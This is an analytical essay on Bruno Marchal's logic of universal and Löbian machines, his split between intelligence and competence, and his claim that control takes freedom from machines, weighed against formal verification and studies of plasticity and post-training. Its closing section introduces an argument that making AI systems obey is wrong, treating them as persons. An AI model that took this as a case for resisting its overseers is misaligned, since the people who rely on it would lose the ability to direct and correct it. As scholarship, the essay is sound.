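# Bruno Marchal on machine intelligence, competence and freedom

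## Marchal, Mechanism and the universal machine

Bruno Marchal is a Belgian logician. According to a paraphrase by another member of an online discussion group, he holds that intelligence and competence are different. On this view, a universal machine, roughly a computer that can run any program, is intelligent before anyone has given it a skill, and it loses freedom as people make it competent and bring it under control. Marchal himself has written at length about the logic that would have to support this view.

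The group is the Everything List, whose members argue about consciousness, computation and theories on which all possible worlds exist. Marchal's long, often combative exchanges there are a good source for how he defines his terms. His main formal work is a doctoral thesis, *Calculabilité, physique et cognition*, which he defended at the University of Lille on 2 June 1998. It mainly argues that, if people are machines, the laws of physics must follow from the psychology of machines. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, a memoir he finished in French in 2000, Marchal (2023) traces the project to his asking, at the age of eight, whether an amoeba survives when it divides in two. By his account, the Université Libre de Bruxelles, where he worked at an artificial intelligence institute called IRIDIA, refused an earlier 750-page version without giving him a hearing. The examiners' only recorded complaint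 was that it contained no original results. The Lille thesis won one of the newspaper *Le Monde*'s university research prizes in 1998. His later publications include three papers in *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology* between 2013 and 2017, according to a reading list of his from August 2020 that Liu (2020) quotes in a reply on the Everything List.

### Mechanism as a hypothesis

All of this work starts from Mechanism, also called computationalism, the hypothesis that a person could survive the replacement of every part of the body, including the brain, by a digital substitute at a fine enough level. When Marchal lectures on it, he drops a pencil on the desk and asks the audience whether they have survived. He then asks whether they would survive with an artificial heart, and continues step by step to an artificial brain. A computationalist answers yes at every step.

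People often balk at replacing the brain, because they think that if a surgeon gave them someone else's, that other person would wake up in their body. Marchal agrees, but answers that what matters is the level at which the replacement is made. Replacing chapter 4 of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* with chapter 4 of *Alice in Wonderland* would spoil the book, but replacing each letter of the chapter with a copy of itself would leave the book unchanged. Mechanism is the bet that for each person there is a level at which replacing the parts would likewise preserve the person. Nobody has to know which level it is, and on Marchal's account nobody could know for certain.

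His full statement of the hypothesis adds two assumptions to this bet. One is Church's thesis, according to which all universal computing systems can imitate one another exactly. The other is that the truths of arithmetic do not depend on who is thinking about them.

Marchal takes Mechanism as a premise and asks what follows, without arguing that it is true. He thinks this is the unusual part of his approach, since most of the literature since Descartes argues for or against the idea. His own philosophical views, he writes, "will remain" private. Almost two decades later, in a July post, Marchal (2019) still called Mechanism "my working hypothesis".

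In that post Marchal was replying to John Clark, another member of the list, who thought the caution was overdone. Clark argued that the atoms in a body are replaced over time, so everyone has in effect already survived one brain transplant and has no reason to fear the next. Marchal replied that one can conceive of a copy that behaves exactly like the original even though the original has died. A person can know that he is conscious without being able to prove it, but he cannot know before the operation that Mechanism is true, and he cannot prove it even afterward. The two men disagree less than their tone suggests, because Clark was offering a reason to accept the surgery and Marchal was denying only that anyone has a proof.

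Marchal's conclusions about people depend on Mechanism, so a reader who finds one of them intolerable can count it against Mechanism. His results about machines are more secure, because the theorems he borrows from logic hold for the machines they describe whether or not people are machines. He needs Mechanism only to apply those theorems to people. We could therefore assess a claim about the intelligence of machines without settling whether a person would survive an artificial brain.

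### One machine that runs them all

A universal machine can run any program it is given, if it has enough time and memory. Marchal's first computer is a good example. As a schoolteacher in Brussels, he bought a TRS-80, a home computer programmed in BASIC. He wanted his pupils to learn LOGO, a language in which the programmer draws by steering a small "turtle" around the screen, so he wrote a BASIC program that read LOGO instructions and carried them out. A pupil could then type in a drawing program, and the TRS-80 would run it as if it had been built for LOGO.

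A numerical example shows the same idea. Suppose that in a numbered list of every possible program, program 5 doubles its input and program 8 squares it. A universal machine takes two numbers, the first to pick the program and the second to serve as its input. It returns 6 when given 5 and 3, and 9 when given 8 and 3. In Marchal's notation, it computes phi_n(m), the result of program n on input m. If program n runs forever on that input, so does the universal machine.

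Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a universal machine exists. Logicians independently proposed several definitions of computation, including Turing's, and all of them turned out to define the same functions. This is the main evidence for Church's thesis, and it is why one can speak of universality without specifying a particular computer. Universal machines can still differ in speed, and one may take a million times longer than another to do the same job.

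Marchal uses "machine" to mean a mathematical object. A Turing machine is a set of short instructions that can be coded as a number, and a desktop computer is one physical implementation of it. Clark objected that no program in history has worked out 2 + 2 without hardware made of matter. Whoever is right about matter, the same theorems apply to a Turing machine on paper and one in silicon.

### Seven axioms are enough

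Universality requires very little, and the claim about intelligence depends on this fact. In the 2019 post, Marchal sets out the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of the whole numbers. Besides ordinary logic, the axioms use only zero, addition, multiplication and s(x), the successor of x, which is the next number after x.

1. 0 ≠ s(x). Zero comes after no number.
2. If x ≠ y, then s(x) ≠ s(y). Different numbers have different successors.
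3. If x ≠ 0, then x = s(y) for some y. Every number except zero comes after some number.
4. x + 0 = x. Adding zero to a number leaves it as it was.
5. x + s(y) = s(x + y). Adding the number after y gives a result one higher than adding y.
6. x × 0 = 0. Any number times zero is zero.
7. x × s(y) = (x × y) + x. Multiplying by the number after y gives one more x than multiplying by y.

The first three axioms arrange the numbers in a line. Axioms 4 and 5 define addition, and the last two define multiplication. For example, 2 is s(s(0)), so 2 + 2 is s(s(0)) + s(s(0)). Applying axiom 5 twice moves the two successor signs of the second number to the outside, which gives s(s(s(s(0)) + 0)). Axiom 4 then removes the zero, leaving s(s(s(s(0)))), or 4.

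Robinson arithmetic is elementary, but it can run any program, because a computation leaves a record that can be coded as a number. "Program 5 stops on input 3 and returns 6" then becomes the arithmetical statement that some number codes a complete run of program 5 from 3 to 6. Logicians call a statement that some number passes a purely mechanical check a Σ1 (sigma-one) sentence, and Robinson arithmetic proves every true one. To run a program, one can therefore derive the consequences of the seven axioms one after another until a proof appears that the program has stopped with a particular answer. This would be an extremely slow computer, but a universal one. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal treats the power to prove all true Σ1 sentences as another way of describing universality.

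The theory is still weak. It proves 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2, and so on for any particular number, but it cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x. Axiom 4 states only that x + 0 = x.

### Induction and the Löbian machine

Robinson arithmetic lacks induction, the principle that if zero has some property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. Adding one such axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express turns Robinson arithmetic into Peano arithmetic, which can prove the general rule in two steps. First, 0 + 0 = 0 by axiom 4. Second, if 0 + x = x, then 0 + s(x) = s(0 + x) = s(x) by axiom 5. By induction, 0 + x = x for every x.

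Induction also lets a theory prove general facts about programs and proofs, including its own, because these are coded as numbers. Marchal calls a machine with this ability Löbian. His standard example is Peano arithmetic, or more exactly a program that prints its theorems. The name comes from the logician M. H. Löb, who proved in 1955 that if such a machine can prove "if I can prove p, then p is true", it can also prove p.

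In the 2019 post, Marchal uses the two theories to distinguish what exists, which requires only the seven axioms, from an observer, which also requires induction. Robinson arithmetic, the weaker theory, can imitate Peano arithmetic. "Peano arithmetic proves that 0 + x = x for every x" is a true Σ1 sentence, because it amounts to the existence of a certain proof, so Robinson arithmetic proves it. But Robinson arithmetic does not prove the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x. It can reproduce each step of the Peano machine's reasoning but cannot check whether the reasoning is right.

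Clark complained that he would not know a Löbian machine if he saw one, and that nobody but Marchal used the term. Marchal conceded that no general method can identify Löbian machines, but the same is true of most interesting properties of programs, and it is easy to build a Löbian machine by writing a theorem prover for Peano arithmetic. The term is Marchal's, but the logic behind it is standard.

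### The box and Gödel's second theorem

Marchal writes []p for "the machine proves p". In arithmetic, []p states that some number codes a proof of p, using a coding that Kurt Gödel worked out in 1931. Because []p is about numbers, the machine can prove things about it, and boxes can be nested. Peano arithmetic proves []p → [][]p for every p, meaning that if the machine proves p, it also proves that it proves p. For every Σ1 sentence p, it also proves p → []p, which Marchal interprets as the machine knowing that it is universal.

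Here f stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. A machine is consistent if it never proves a contradiction or, equivalently, never proves f, so the sentence ¬[]f expresses its consistency. Marchal also writes this as <>t, where t is a plain truth and <>p is short for ¬[]¬p.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent machine of this kind can prove its own consistency. The proof starts from a sentence g that amounts to "the machine does not prove g". If the machine proved g, it would also prove that it had proved g, which contradicts g. A consistent machine therefore never proves g, so g is true. A Löbian machine can follow this reasoning about itself, so it proves "if I am consistent, then g". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove g, which a consistent machine cannot do.

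The limit applies to the machine's proofs about itself. A stronger theory can prove Peano arithmetic consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency. Consistency also does not guarantee truth. Since Peano arithmetic cannot prove ¬[]f, adding the false axiom []f to it produces no contradiction. Marchal blurs this distinction in *The Amoeba's Secret*, where a footnote defines a consistent machine as one that cannot prove false propositions, which is a stronger property than consistency.

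The theorem also explains why he reads the box as belief. He gave this explanation in September 2012 in *questions on machines, belief, awareness, and knowledge*, replying to Tenneson (2012), who had asked about B, his other symbol for the box. Whatever a person knows must be true, so a box that stood for knowledge would have to obey []p → p, and the machine should be able to prove that formula. With f in place of p, the formula becomes []f → f, which is equivalent to ¬[]f, the sentence a consistent machine cannot prove.

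In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal offers several loose readings of that sentence, "with a grain of salt", among them "I am honest" and "I am intelligent". He suggests only that the same axioms may capture something that consistency, honesty and consciousness have in common, not that the three are the same. Twenty years later, replying to a message about levels of cognition in Buddhism, he wrote in a post that Liu quotes that the universal machine "is born illuminated". In that post, the machine begins with plain truth, p, and its trouble starts when it attaches itself to a particular body or representation, []p. He asked for a grain of salt there too.

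## Why a machine with no skills can count as intelligent

Marchal defined both intelligence and competence ten years before he wrote that the universal machine is born illuminated. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) recommended the idea of a technological singularity, a point at which self-improving machines set off runaway progress, to the list's members. Another member, Jason Resch, asked what the upper limit of intelligence might be. Marchal replied on 5 April 2010 that he would distinguish intelligence from competence.

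Marchal defined intelligence as "an amount of self-introspection ability". The machines that have this ability are Löbian machines, which he described as universal machines that know they are universal. Humans qualify if they have the courage and motivation to examine themselves. Peano arithmetic and ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, also qualify. Marchal wrote that these theories are as intelligent as a person whose beliefs are correct, although they know different things. He concluded that the singularity had already happened, with the discovery of the Löbian machine.

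Peano arithmetic cannot play chess or hold a conversation, but it can prove things about its own proofs, which is all this definition requires. Robinson arithmetic is universal but not Löbian, so it is not intelligent by the 2010 wording. Reasoning about one's own proofs is arguably a skill too, though a very general one.

The word "amount" also fits badly with the examples. ZF proves far more than Peano arithmetic, including that Peano arithmetic is consistent, yet Marchal ranks the two as equals. In practice he uses the definition as a threshold.

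A member posting as Skeletori wondered whether a Löbian machine in the real world would have to prove itself incorruptible before it could trust its own logic. On 7 April Marchal answered that such a machine can prove that it cannot prove this. It cannot express its own correctness, though it can define correctness for simpler machines. It can only hope, bet and weigh what is plausible when it reasons about itself. He compared it to an ideal scientist, who knows that theories about reality are never proofs.

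If "incorruptible" means consistent, the first part of that answer is slightly too strong. An inconsistent machine proves everything, so a machine that proves "there is something I cannot prove" also proves its own consistency, which a consistent machine cannot do, by Gödel's theorem. A consistent Löbian machine proves only the conditional, "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am consistent".

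### Competence as the power to learn

In the same post, Marchal measured competence by the classes of computable functions that a machine can recognise from examples of inputs and outputs. When another member, Brent Meeker, later asked for references, Marchal (2011) pointed to inductive inference, a branch of computability theory that began with E. M. Gold's papers of the 1960s.

In the basic version, a learner receives the values of an unknown function one at a time, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. After each value it names a program that might compute the function. It succeeds if it eventually names a correct program and never changes its guess again, although it gets no signal when this happens. One simple learner always guesses the polynomial of lowest degree that fits. Given the values 0 and 1, it guesses x. When the next value is 4, it switches to x², and it keeps that guess after 9 and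 16. This learner succeeds on every polynomial, so the polynomials are a class it can learn.

Lenore and Manuel Blum proved in 1975 that two classes of functions can each be learnable even though no single learner can learn both. One class contains the functions that are zero from some point on, which a learner can learn by always guessing that only zeros remain. The other contains self-describing functions, where f(0) is the number of a program that computes f, so a learner only has to read the first value.

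Suppose one learner could master both classes. We can then write a program that outputs its own number (a standard construction allows this) and continues with zeros while it simulates the learner. When it finds a point at which the learner's guess predicts another zero, it outputs 1 instead, then returns to zeros and repeats the process. It will always find such a point, because if the zeros went on forever, the function would belong to the first class and the learner would eventually have to predict them. The resulting function describes itself, so it belongs to the second class, but the learner's guesses about it are wrong infinitely often.

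Marchal inferred that two learning machines are "uncomputably more competent" than one, and that talk of a singularity point therefore makes no sense. Citing work by John Case and Carl Smith, he added that machines also gain competence if they may make errors or change their minds. For example, a learner that may settle on a program with one wrong value can learn classes that a learner whose final program must be perfect cannot. In the 2011 post he described the possible competences as a lattice, an ordering in which many pairs cannot be ranked.

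The theorem rules out a best learner, but it is much weaker evidence against a singularity, because one machine can still learn everything another learns and more. The theory also doesn't account for speed, so a learner that needs a billion years to settle on an answer counts as successful.

Marchal also wrote in April 2010 that tests and exams can evaluate competence but not intelligence. Four days later Resch proposed to measure intelligence by how fast a machine finds proofs, how well it predicts sequences and how far it can compress data. In Marchal's terms these would be exams in competence. But the contrast is less sharp than he makes it. No general method can tell from a program whether it is Löbian or which functions it can learn. An exam gives evidence about learning from a few samples, and one could just as well test provability by asking a machine to prove []p → [][]p. An exam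 could not establish that all of the machine's beliefs are correct, which Marchal assumed when he ranked Peano arithmetic with people.

### Deep Blue and the baby

By 2018 Marchal's use of "competence" had shifted. *Towards Conscious AI Systems* (Thrift, 2018) announced a symposium, and John Clark objected that nobody can tell a conscious AI from an unconscious one if both are intelligent. Clark's test for intelligence was whether a thing can outsmart you. Marchal replied on 10 November that intelligence "in your sense of competence" does not require consciousness. His example was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which he thought showed some competence at chess and no sign of consciousness.

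Competence here means skill at a task. Deep Blue's engineers built it to play chess, and it would score close to zero on the 2010 measure, which counts only what a machine can learn from examples. Marchal also said that intelligence as competence "is not well defined", eight years after he had defined competence exactly. He may have meant only Clark's use of the word.

Earlier in the same thread he ascribed experience to every "virgin" universal machine, meaning one that nobody has yet programmed. This requires only universality, whereas the 2010 post also required induction. But the claim is about consciousness. He had written in 2010 that intelligence entails consciousness, which does not imply that everything conscious is intelligent.

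The comparison with a baby comes from Resch. Clark (2024), in *Claude 3.5 sonnet*, had praised a new language model for beating a rival on most benchmarks, and a member who posts as PGC replied that doing well on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence. On 28 June PGC suggested that intelligence is the potential to reflect, together with openness to new approaches, and that people seem to lose some of that openness as they acquire abilities. Resch replied on 2 July that this was Marchal's distinction between competence and intelligence, and that Marchal "might say that a baby is maximally intelligent, yet minimally competent".

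Resch's "might" shows that he was guessing, and his guess fits Marchal's 2010 definitions poorly. A baby learns a great deal from examples, which Marchal then treated as the mark of competence, and it does not reflect on the limits of what it can prove. Resch's sentence makes sense if competence means skill already acquired and intelligence means openness, but those meanings are closer to PGC's account than to Marchal's in 2010.

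### Can a machine call itself intelligent?

In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal loosely reads ¬[]f as "I am intelligent". This suggests another definition, in which a machine is stupid if it asserts that it is intelligent or asserts that it is stupid, and intelligent otherwise. Marchal's posts of April 2010 do not contain this definition, and the following test of it is not his.

Let "intelligent" mean consistent, "stupid" mean inconsistent, and "asserts" mean proves. A machine that asserts its own intelligence then proves ¬[]f, which is equivalent to []f → f. By Löb's theorem it also proves f, so it is inconsistent and, in this sense, stupid. Provability logic (G) expresses this as the theorem []¬[]f → []f.

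For a machine that asserts its own stupidity, the corresponding formula is [][]f → []f, which G does not prove. Logicians test such formulas on diagrams of "worlds" connected by arrows, where []p is true at a world if p is true at every world its arrows point to. In a diagram with two worlds and a single arrow from the first to the second, the formula is false at the first world.

- At the second world, []f is true, because there is no world in view where f could fail.
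- At the first world, [][]f is therefore true, because []f is true at the only world it sees.
- But []f is false at the first world, because f is false at the second, as it is everywhere.

The formula is false at the first world. Every theorem of G is true at every world of a diagram like this one, so the formula is not a theorem.

A real example is the machine formed by adding the axiom []f to Peano arithmetic, which falsely states that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The enlarged machine is still consistent. Since it can prove whatever Peano arithmetic can, it also proves that it is itself inconsistent. It is therefore merely mistaken when it asserts its own stupidity.

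We can repair the definition by assuming that the machine is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If a sound machine proved []f, it would be inconsistent. Sound machines are consistent, so it never proves []f. By Gödel's theorem, it never proves ¬[]f either. Marchal's 2010 comparison of people with Peano arithmetic already had a similar condition, since he applied it only to people whose beliefs are correct. But he told Skeletori that a machine cannot express its own soundness. If intelligence requires soundness, the machine has no sentence that fully means "I am intelligent", and ¬[]f expresses only one consequence of being intelligent.

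The test concerns what a machine can prove, but a machine can also guess. In the 2011 post, Marchal wrote that a Löbian machine that learns by inductive inference can infer some truths about itself that it cannot prove. Its own consistency is the obvious example. After running for a long time without reaching a contradiction, the machine may bet that it never will. This bet does not make it inconsistent unless it adds the bet as an axiom of the form "I, with this axiom included, am consistent".

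The negative definition has a more basic defect: a pebble satisfies it. A pebble asserts nothing, so it asserts neither its intelligence nor its stupidity. The 2010 definition excludes pebbles because they cannot introspect, and the negative definition could exclude them too if it applied only to Löbian machines. Whether a machine counted as intelligent would then depend mostly on its ability to reason about itself, and making neither assertion would count in its favour only if it were able to make them.

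Universality alone might not exclude the pebble. Replying to Meeker that September, Marchal (2010) accepted that "rocks eventually do compute everything", but only in a loose sense, similar to the way the quantum vacuum superposes all the states of the universe. Such a rock still proves nothing in particular about itself.

### Success, efficiency and the word "intelligence"

The best-known formal definition takes the opposite approach and looks only at results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score an agent π by its success across all computable environments:

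Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, with a maximum of 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments therefore get more weight. An environment that needs a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024.

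Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by what an agent achieves. A program that prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic and ignores its surroundings would score badly on their measure, because it would collect rewards only by accident. A bare universal machine has no score until someone supplies a program, and then the score depends on the program. Marchal's definition is instead based on what a machine can understand about itself, whether or not it achieves anything.

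Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises expected reward using a universal method of prediction. Resch asked PGC whether it would count as generally intelligent. PGC asked why a truly general intelligence should have to maximise anything, since reflection could also lead it to question the goal. Resch replied that the definition leaves the choice of goal open, but that nothing can demonstrate intelligence without some goal. He then granted that questioning one's goals is part of general intelligence, though he still wanted intelligence to show in behaviour.

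The single score also has a technical problem. Bennett (2022) notes that AIXI is incomputable and that its behaviour depends on which universal machine it runs on. K has the same dependence, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* keeps the idea of achieving many goals in many environments but denies that any single quantity can capture it without arbitrary choices. Marchal's lattice of competences is consistent with this view, and the Blums' theorem supports it mathematically in the case of learning, since neither of their two learners can do everything the other does.

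The AI researcher François Chollet is closer to Marchal in one respect, because he also distinguishes intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chess skill that designers wrote into a program does not count toward its intelligence.

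Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn, which is close to what Marchal called competence in 2010, although Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns and Marchal measures how much it can eventually learn. How quickly Resch's baby learns would therefore matter to Chollet, but under Marchal's 2010 definitions it would not affect whether the baby is intelligent.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. Clark and Marchal could agree on every theorem that Peano arithmetic proves and every task it fails at, and still disagree on whether to call it intelligent. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) argues that usage determines what such a word means and that nobody can set its meaning by decree. Usage favours Clark here, since few people would say that a list of arithmetical theorems is as intelligent as they are. Marchal can define the term differently,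 but he cannot then assume that what people ordinarily believe about intelligent beings applies to whatever meets his definition.

His further claim that intelligence "entails both consciousness and free-will" is more than a choice of words. He presented it in April 2010 as his opinion, and the theorems about Löbian machines do not establish it, because they concern what a machine proves and would still hold if the machine felt nothing. Clark accepted that people show evidence of intelligence but denied that they show any of consciousness, unless one assumes that intelligence implies consciousness. Marchal replied that other people's resemblance to oneself, especially in their emotions, is also evidence of consciousness, though not proof. Peano arithmetic has no emotional behaviour, so in its case the argument would have to rest on self-reference alone.

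## How competence and control are said to reduce freedom

The view that machines lose freedom as people make them competent combines three claims: that a machine needs intelligence to gain competence, that competence then works against intelligence, and that control takes away a freedom the universal machine had before. In Marchal's writings, only the claim about control is supported by a theorem.

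Marchal's clearest text on the need for intelligence is a quotation in *The Amoeba's Secret* from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that a person's intelligence is superior only insofar as he can learn from his own and other people's mistakes. If intelligence means openness to correction, any machine that learns must have some, because a learner that never revised a guess would keep its first one. But engineers can also build in a skill directly, as IBM's did with much of Deep Blue's chess. The claim that any machine that learns must have some intelligence fails under Marchal's 2010 definition of intelligence as the ability to introspect, because the learner that always guesses the polynomial of lowest degree masters every polynomial without proving anything about itself.

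In the 1980s, inspired by Ehud Shapiro's research on the automatic correction of programs, Marchal began developing ANIMA, a program that combined learning with a kind of introspection. It learned by continually correcting itself at different levels of its own description.

The evidence for the claim that competence works against intelligence is second-hand. In the 2024 thread that Clark began, PGC suggested that people lose openness as they acquire abilities, and Resch took this to be Marchal's distinction. The nearest remark in *The Amoeba's Secret* is a slogan, "Some gardeners are more scientific than some astronomers". Marchal explains that a scientific attitude is a disposition toward modesty and honesty, whatever the field. An expert can therefore lack it, but this weaker claim doesn't imply that learning astronomy makes anyone less scientific.

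### Freedom in "Dear Freedom"

The memoir's chapter "Dear Freedom" covers 1977 to 1987, and its title refers to Marchal's own freedom. As a student, he had wondered whether the logical equations that the biologist René Thomas used to describe bacteria could compute every computable function, which would make a bacterium a small computer. His supervisor, a logician he calls X, had him summarise a published article instead and report on it every week. By Marchal's account, X removed nearly all his original ideas and gave the dissertation a mark that ruled out a national research scholarship. Marchal became a schoolteacher, and he writes that he was happy at "recovering my freedom of thought", which he considers a prerequisite for serious fundamental research.

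This story is about control, but it could also be read as one about competence. X knew a great deal of logic, yet he called Gödel's theorem a finished story and intuitionist logic, which rejects some classical rules of proof, "frankly idiotic". The same chapter also contains a counterexample. Marchal had avoided logic since his time with X, but his programming work on ANIMA made him take it up again, so acquiring a skill widened his interests. A supervisor's power over a student is a social matter, though, and Marchal's argument about machines has a different basis.

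### Security or universality

That basis is a proof he posted to the Everything List on 4 December 2007, in *Key Post 1, toward Church Thesis and Lobian machine* (Marchal, 2007). He calls a universal machine secure if every program it accepts is total, meaning that the program halts with an answer on every input, and he proves that no universal machine is secure.

Suppose that a programming language accepts only total programs. We can list its programs mechanically, shortest first and in alphabetical order where lengths are equal, as p0, p1, p2 and so on. Now define a new function:

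g(n) = pn(n) + 1

To compute g(777), we find program 777, run it on the input 777 and add 1. The same steps work for any input because every program on the list halts, so g is computable and total. The table shows the start of an imaginary list, in which p0 always returns 0, p1 squares its input and p2 adds 5 to its input.

| Function | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
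| p1 | 0 | **1** | 4 |
| p2 | 5 | 6 | **7** |
| g | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Each value of g is one more than the bold number above it, so g differs from p0 on input 0, from p1 on input 1, and from every later program pk on input k. Therefore g is not on the list, and a language that guarantees halting leaves out some computable total functions.

Adding g to the language produces an enlarged language with its own list, from which the same construction produces another missing function. According to a message in the thread *Gödel's Miracle and Why Conventionalism makes no sense in Computer Science*, one can either keep extending the total functions into the transfinite or accept programs that fail to halt on some inputs, in which case one no longer knows what the machine is computing.

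A universal language escapes the contradiction by taking the second option. It contains a program for g, numbered k, but that program never halts on input k. To compute g(k), the machine must first run program k on k, which is the calculation it has just begun, so it keeps starting over. The logician Stephen Kleene had expected the argument to refute Alonzo Church's definition of computability, but this escape convinced him that the definition was right.

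As a result, no program can separate the total programs from the rest. If one could, we could use it to list them all, and the contradiction would return. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property that the functions computed by some programs have and those computed by others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether its function has such a property.

A machine limited to a secure language loses very little competence, but it can no longer imitate every machine of its own kind. One such language requires the programmer to fix the number of repetitions of each loop before the loop starts, so all its programs halt. It can still compute every function that an ordinary computer can finish within 2^(2^n) steps on an input of length n, which covers practically anything anyone has wanted to compute. But it cannot contain its own interpreter, a program u for which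 u(n, m) always equals pn(m), because a programmer could then compute g by writing u(n, n) + 1.

### The step from universality to freedom

Marchal connects the theorem with freedom only in passing. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, he writes that universality makes machines "unpredictable, essentially uncontrollable", and that Church's thesis protects them from any theory that would reduce them completely. In June 2020, after repeating the proof for a sceptical member of the list, he wrote that the universal machine is born hesitating between security and "universality/liberty". He joked that a restricted language could be kept secure by sending anyone who used a forbidden operation to the gulag. He added that a universal machine runs into trouble and that a Löbian machine knows it will.

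Marchal gets from "universality" to "liberty" only by joining the words with a slash. Universality is a range of possible behaviour. A universal machine can run any program, but it runs whichever one someone supplies, and most people would want freedom to include some say in which program runs. In his 2007 proof, Marchal describes the creature that follows the instructions as finite and humble, and he warns against crediting it with cleverness or intelligence. The proof therefore cannot by itself show how intelligence is lost, and it doesn't deal with competence either.

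"Uncontrollable" is also too strong. Rice's theorem rules out any single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but people can often find the answer for a particular program. For example, a program that doubles its input obviously halts. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the 8,700 lines of C in an operating system's core do what their specification requires, assuming that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code work correctly. A checker can also reject every program it fails to verify. Such a checker is consistent with the theorem, but it will reject some harmless programs.

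Control does not always require prediction either. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, but anyone can switch it off after a minute. Thomas Sewell and colleagues extended the work on seL4 in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), where they proved that the system prevents the programs running on it from changing data they have no permission to change. The proof covers programs that nobody has inspected, and it does not restrict what they compute within those limits.

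Marchal's worry is more convincing as a point about engineering. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* argues that it is hard to write a useful system that does not become universal by accident, and that this makes security extremely difficult. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, for example, players can arrange the cards so that the rules force them to carry out the steps of any Turing machine. The designer of a restricted system may therefore leave it more freedom than intended.

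### Installing a program and locking it in

A ticket machine at a railway station often has an ordinary computer inside. The computer could run a chess program or a word processor, but the customer can only choose a destination and pay. The ticket program has made the machine competent, but the computer inside is still universal.

Installing a program fixes n, the number that selects which program a universal machine u runs. If program 5, which doubles numbers, is installed, u(5, m) only doubles m, but u is still universal. Anyone who can change n can make the machine do something else. The station operator prevents this with a locked case and a password, and could have done so just as easily with a useless program.

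Making a machine competent and controlling it are therefore separate operations, although manufacturers often do them together. A universal machine does not have to lose any universality as it gains a skill. For example, a program could play chess when its input begins with the word "chess" and otherwise run the input as a program. It would be as good at chess as the chess program inside it, and it would still be universal.

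Competence may still usually reduce freedom indirectly, through the interests of the people who rely on it. The operator of the ticket machine has a reason to lock it, because a customer who could reprogram it could print free tickets. People restrict useful machines in this way more than useless ones. This explanation doesn't require the diagonal argument or Rice's theorem.

### Does skill make a network worse at learning?

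The division between machine and program is harder to draw in a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. The network's present skill and its ability to learn something new both depend on those weights, so acquiring a skill could damage the ability to learn. Researchers have measured this effect, and their experiments are relevant to the looser idea of intelligence as openness to learning. They do not address Marchal's 2010 definition, because none of them tests whether a network can reason about its own proofs.

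Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), they report that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. The same group largely prevented it by resetting a small fraction of the least-used units throughout training, which let the networks keep acquiring skills. The standard training method, rather than competence itself, therefore seems to reduce the capacity to learn.

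Broad training often makes later learning easier. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder trained a network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles, then taught it to classify other texts. With 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many examples for film reviews and 20 times as many for news articles. This would not automatically count as a gain in intelligence by François Chollet's measure, which adjusts for what a system already knows, but it is plainly not a loss of openness.

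Greater skill can also go with better learning. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le compared 16 image-recognition networks on 12 further sets of images. The networks that did best on ImageNet, the large collection they first learned from, also tended to do best after further training on the new sets, with a correlation of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect match). However, the earlier training helped very little on two small sets that required fine distinctions.

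The result most favourable to the claim about competence comes from a study of language models by Jacob Springer and colleagues. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. One was initially trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained further to follow instructions, the version with the longer initial training scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues attribute this to weights becoming more sensitive to any change as initial training continues, so that later training does more damage to what the model can already do. The longer initial training made the model harder to teach, but the effect was small and appeared only after a very large amount of training.

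The variety of a model's answers is a different measure, and closer to what people mean by control. After a language model's initial training, companies usually post-train it to make its answers more helpful and acceptable. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues asked a 70-billion-weight model for poems at different stages of training and scored how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 20.8% after the model had learned from sample answers, and fell to 10.8% after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. That was less than a quarter of its score before post-training.

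The researchers then changed only the request, asking the model for several poems at once, each with an estimate of its probability. The score rose to about 30%, roughly two-thirds of the original level. The same weights could still produce much of the missing variety if the user knew how to ask for it.

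## What follows for obedient AI and machine rights

Companies post-train language models partly so that they will do what users ask. In the 2024 thread that Clark began, PGC objected to that aim. PGC wrote that most people want servants that are as intelligent as possible and still take orders, which amounts to "the desire for people as tools". The objection holds only if the machines are people, or close to it. Marchal's writings contain most of an argument that they are, and that making them obey is wrong, but its parts come from different posts on different subjects.

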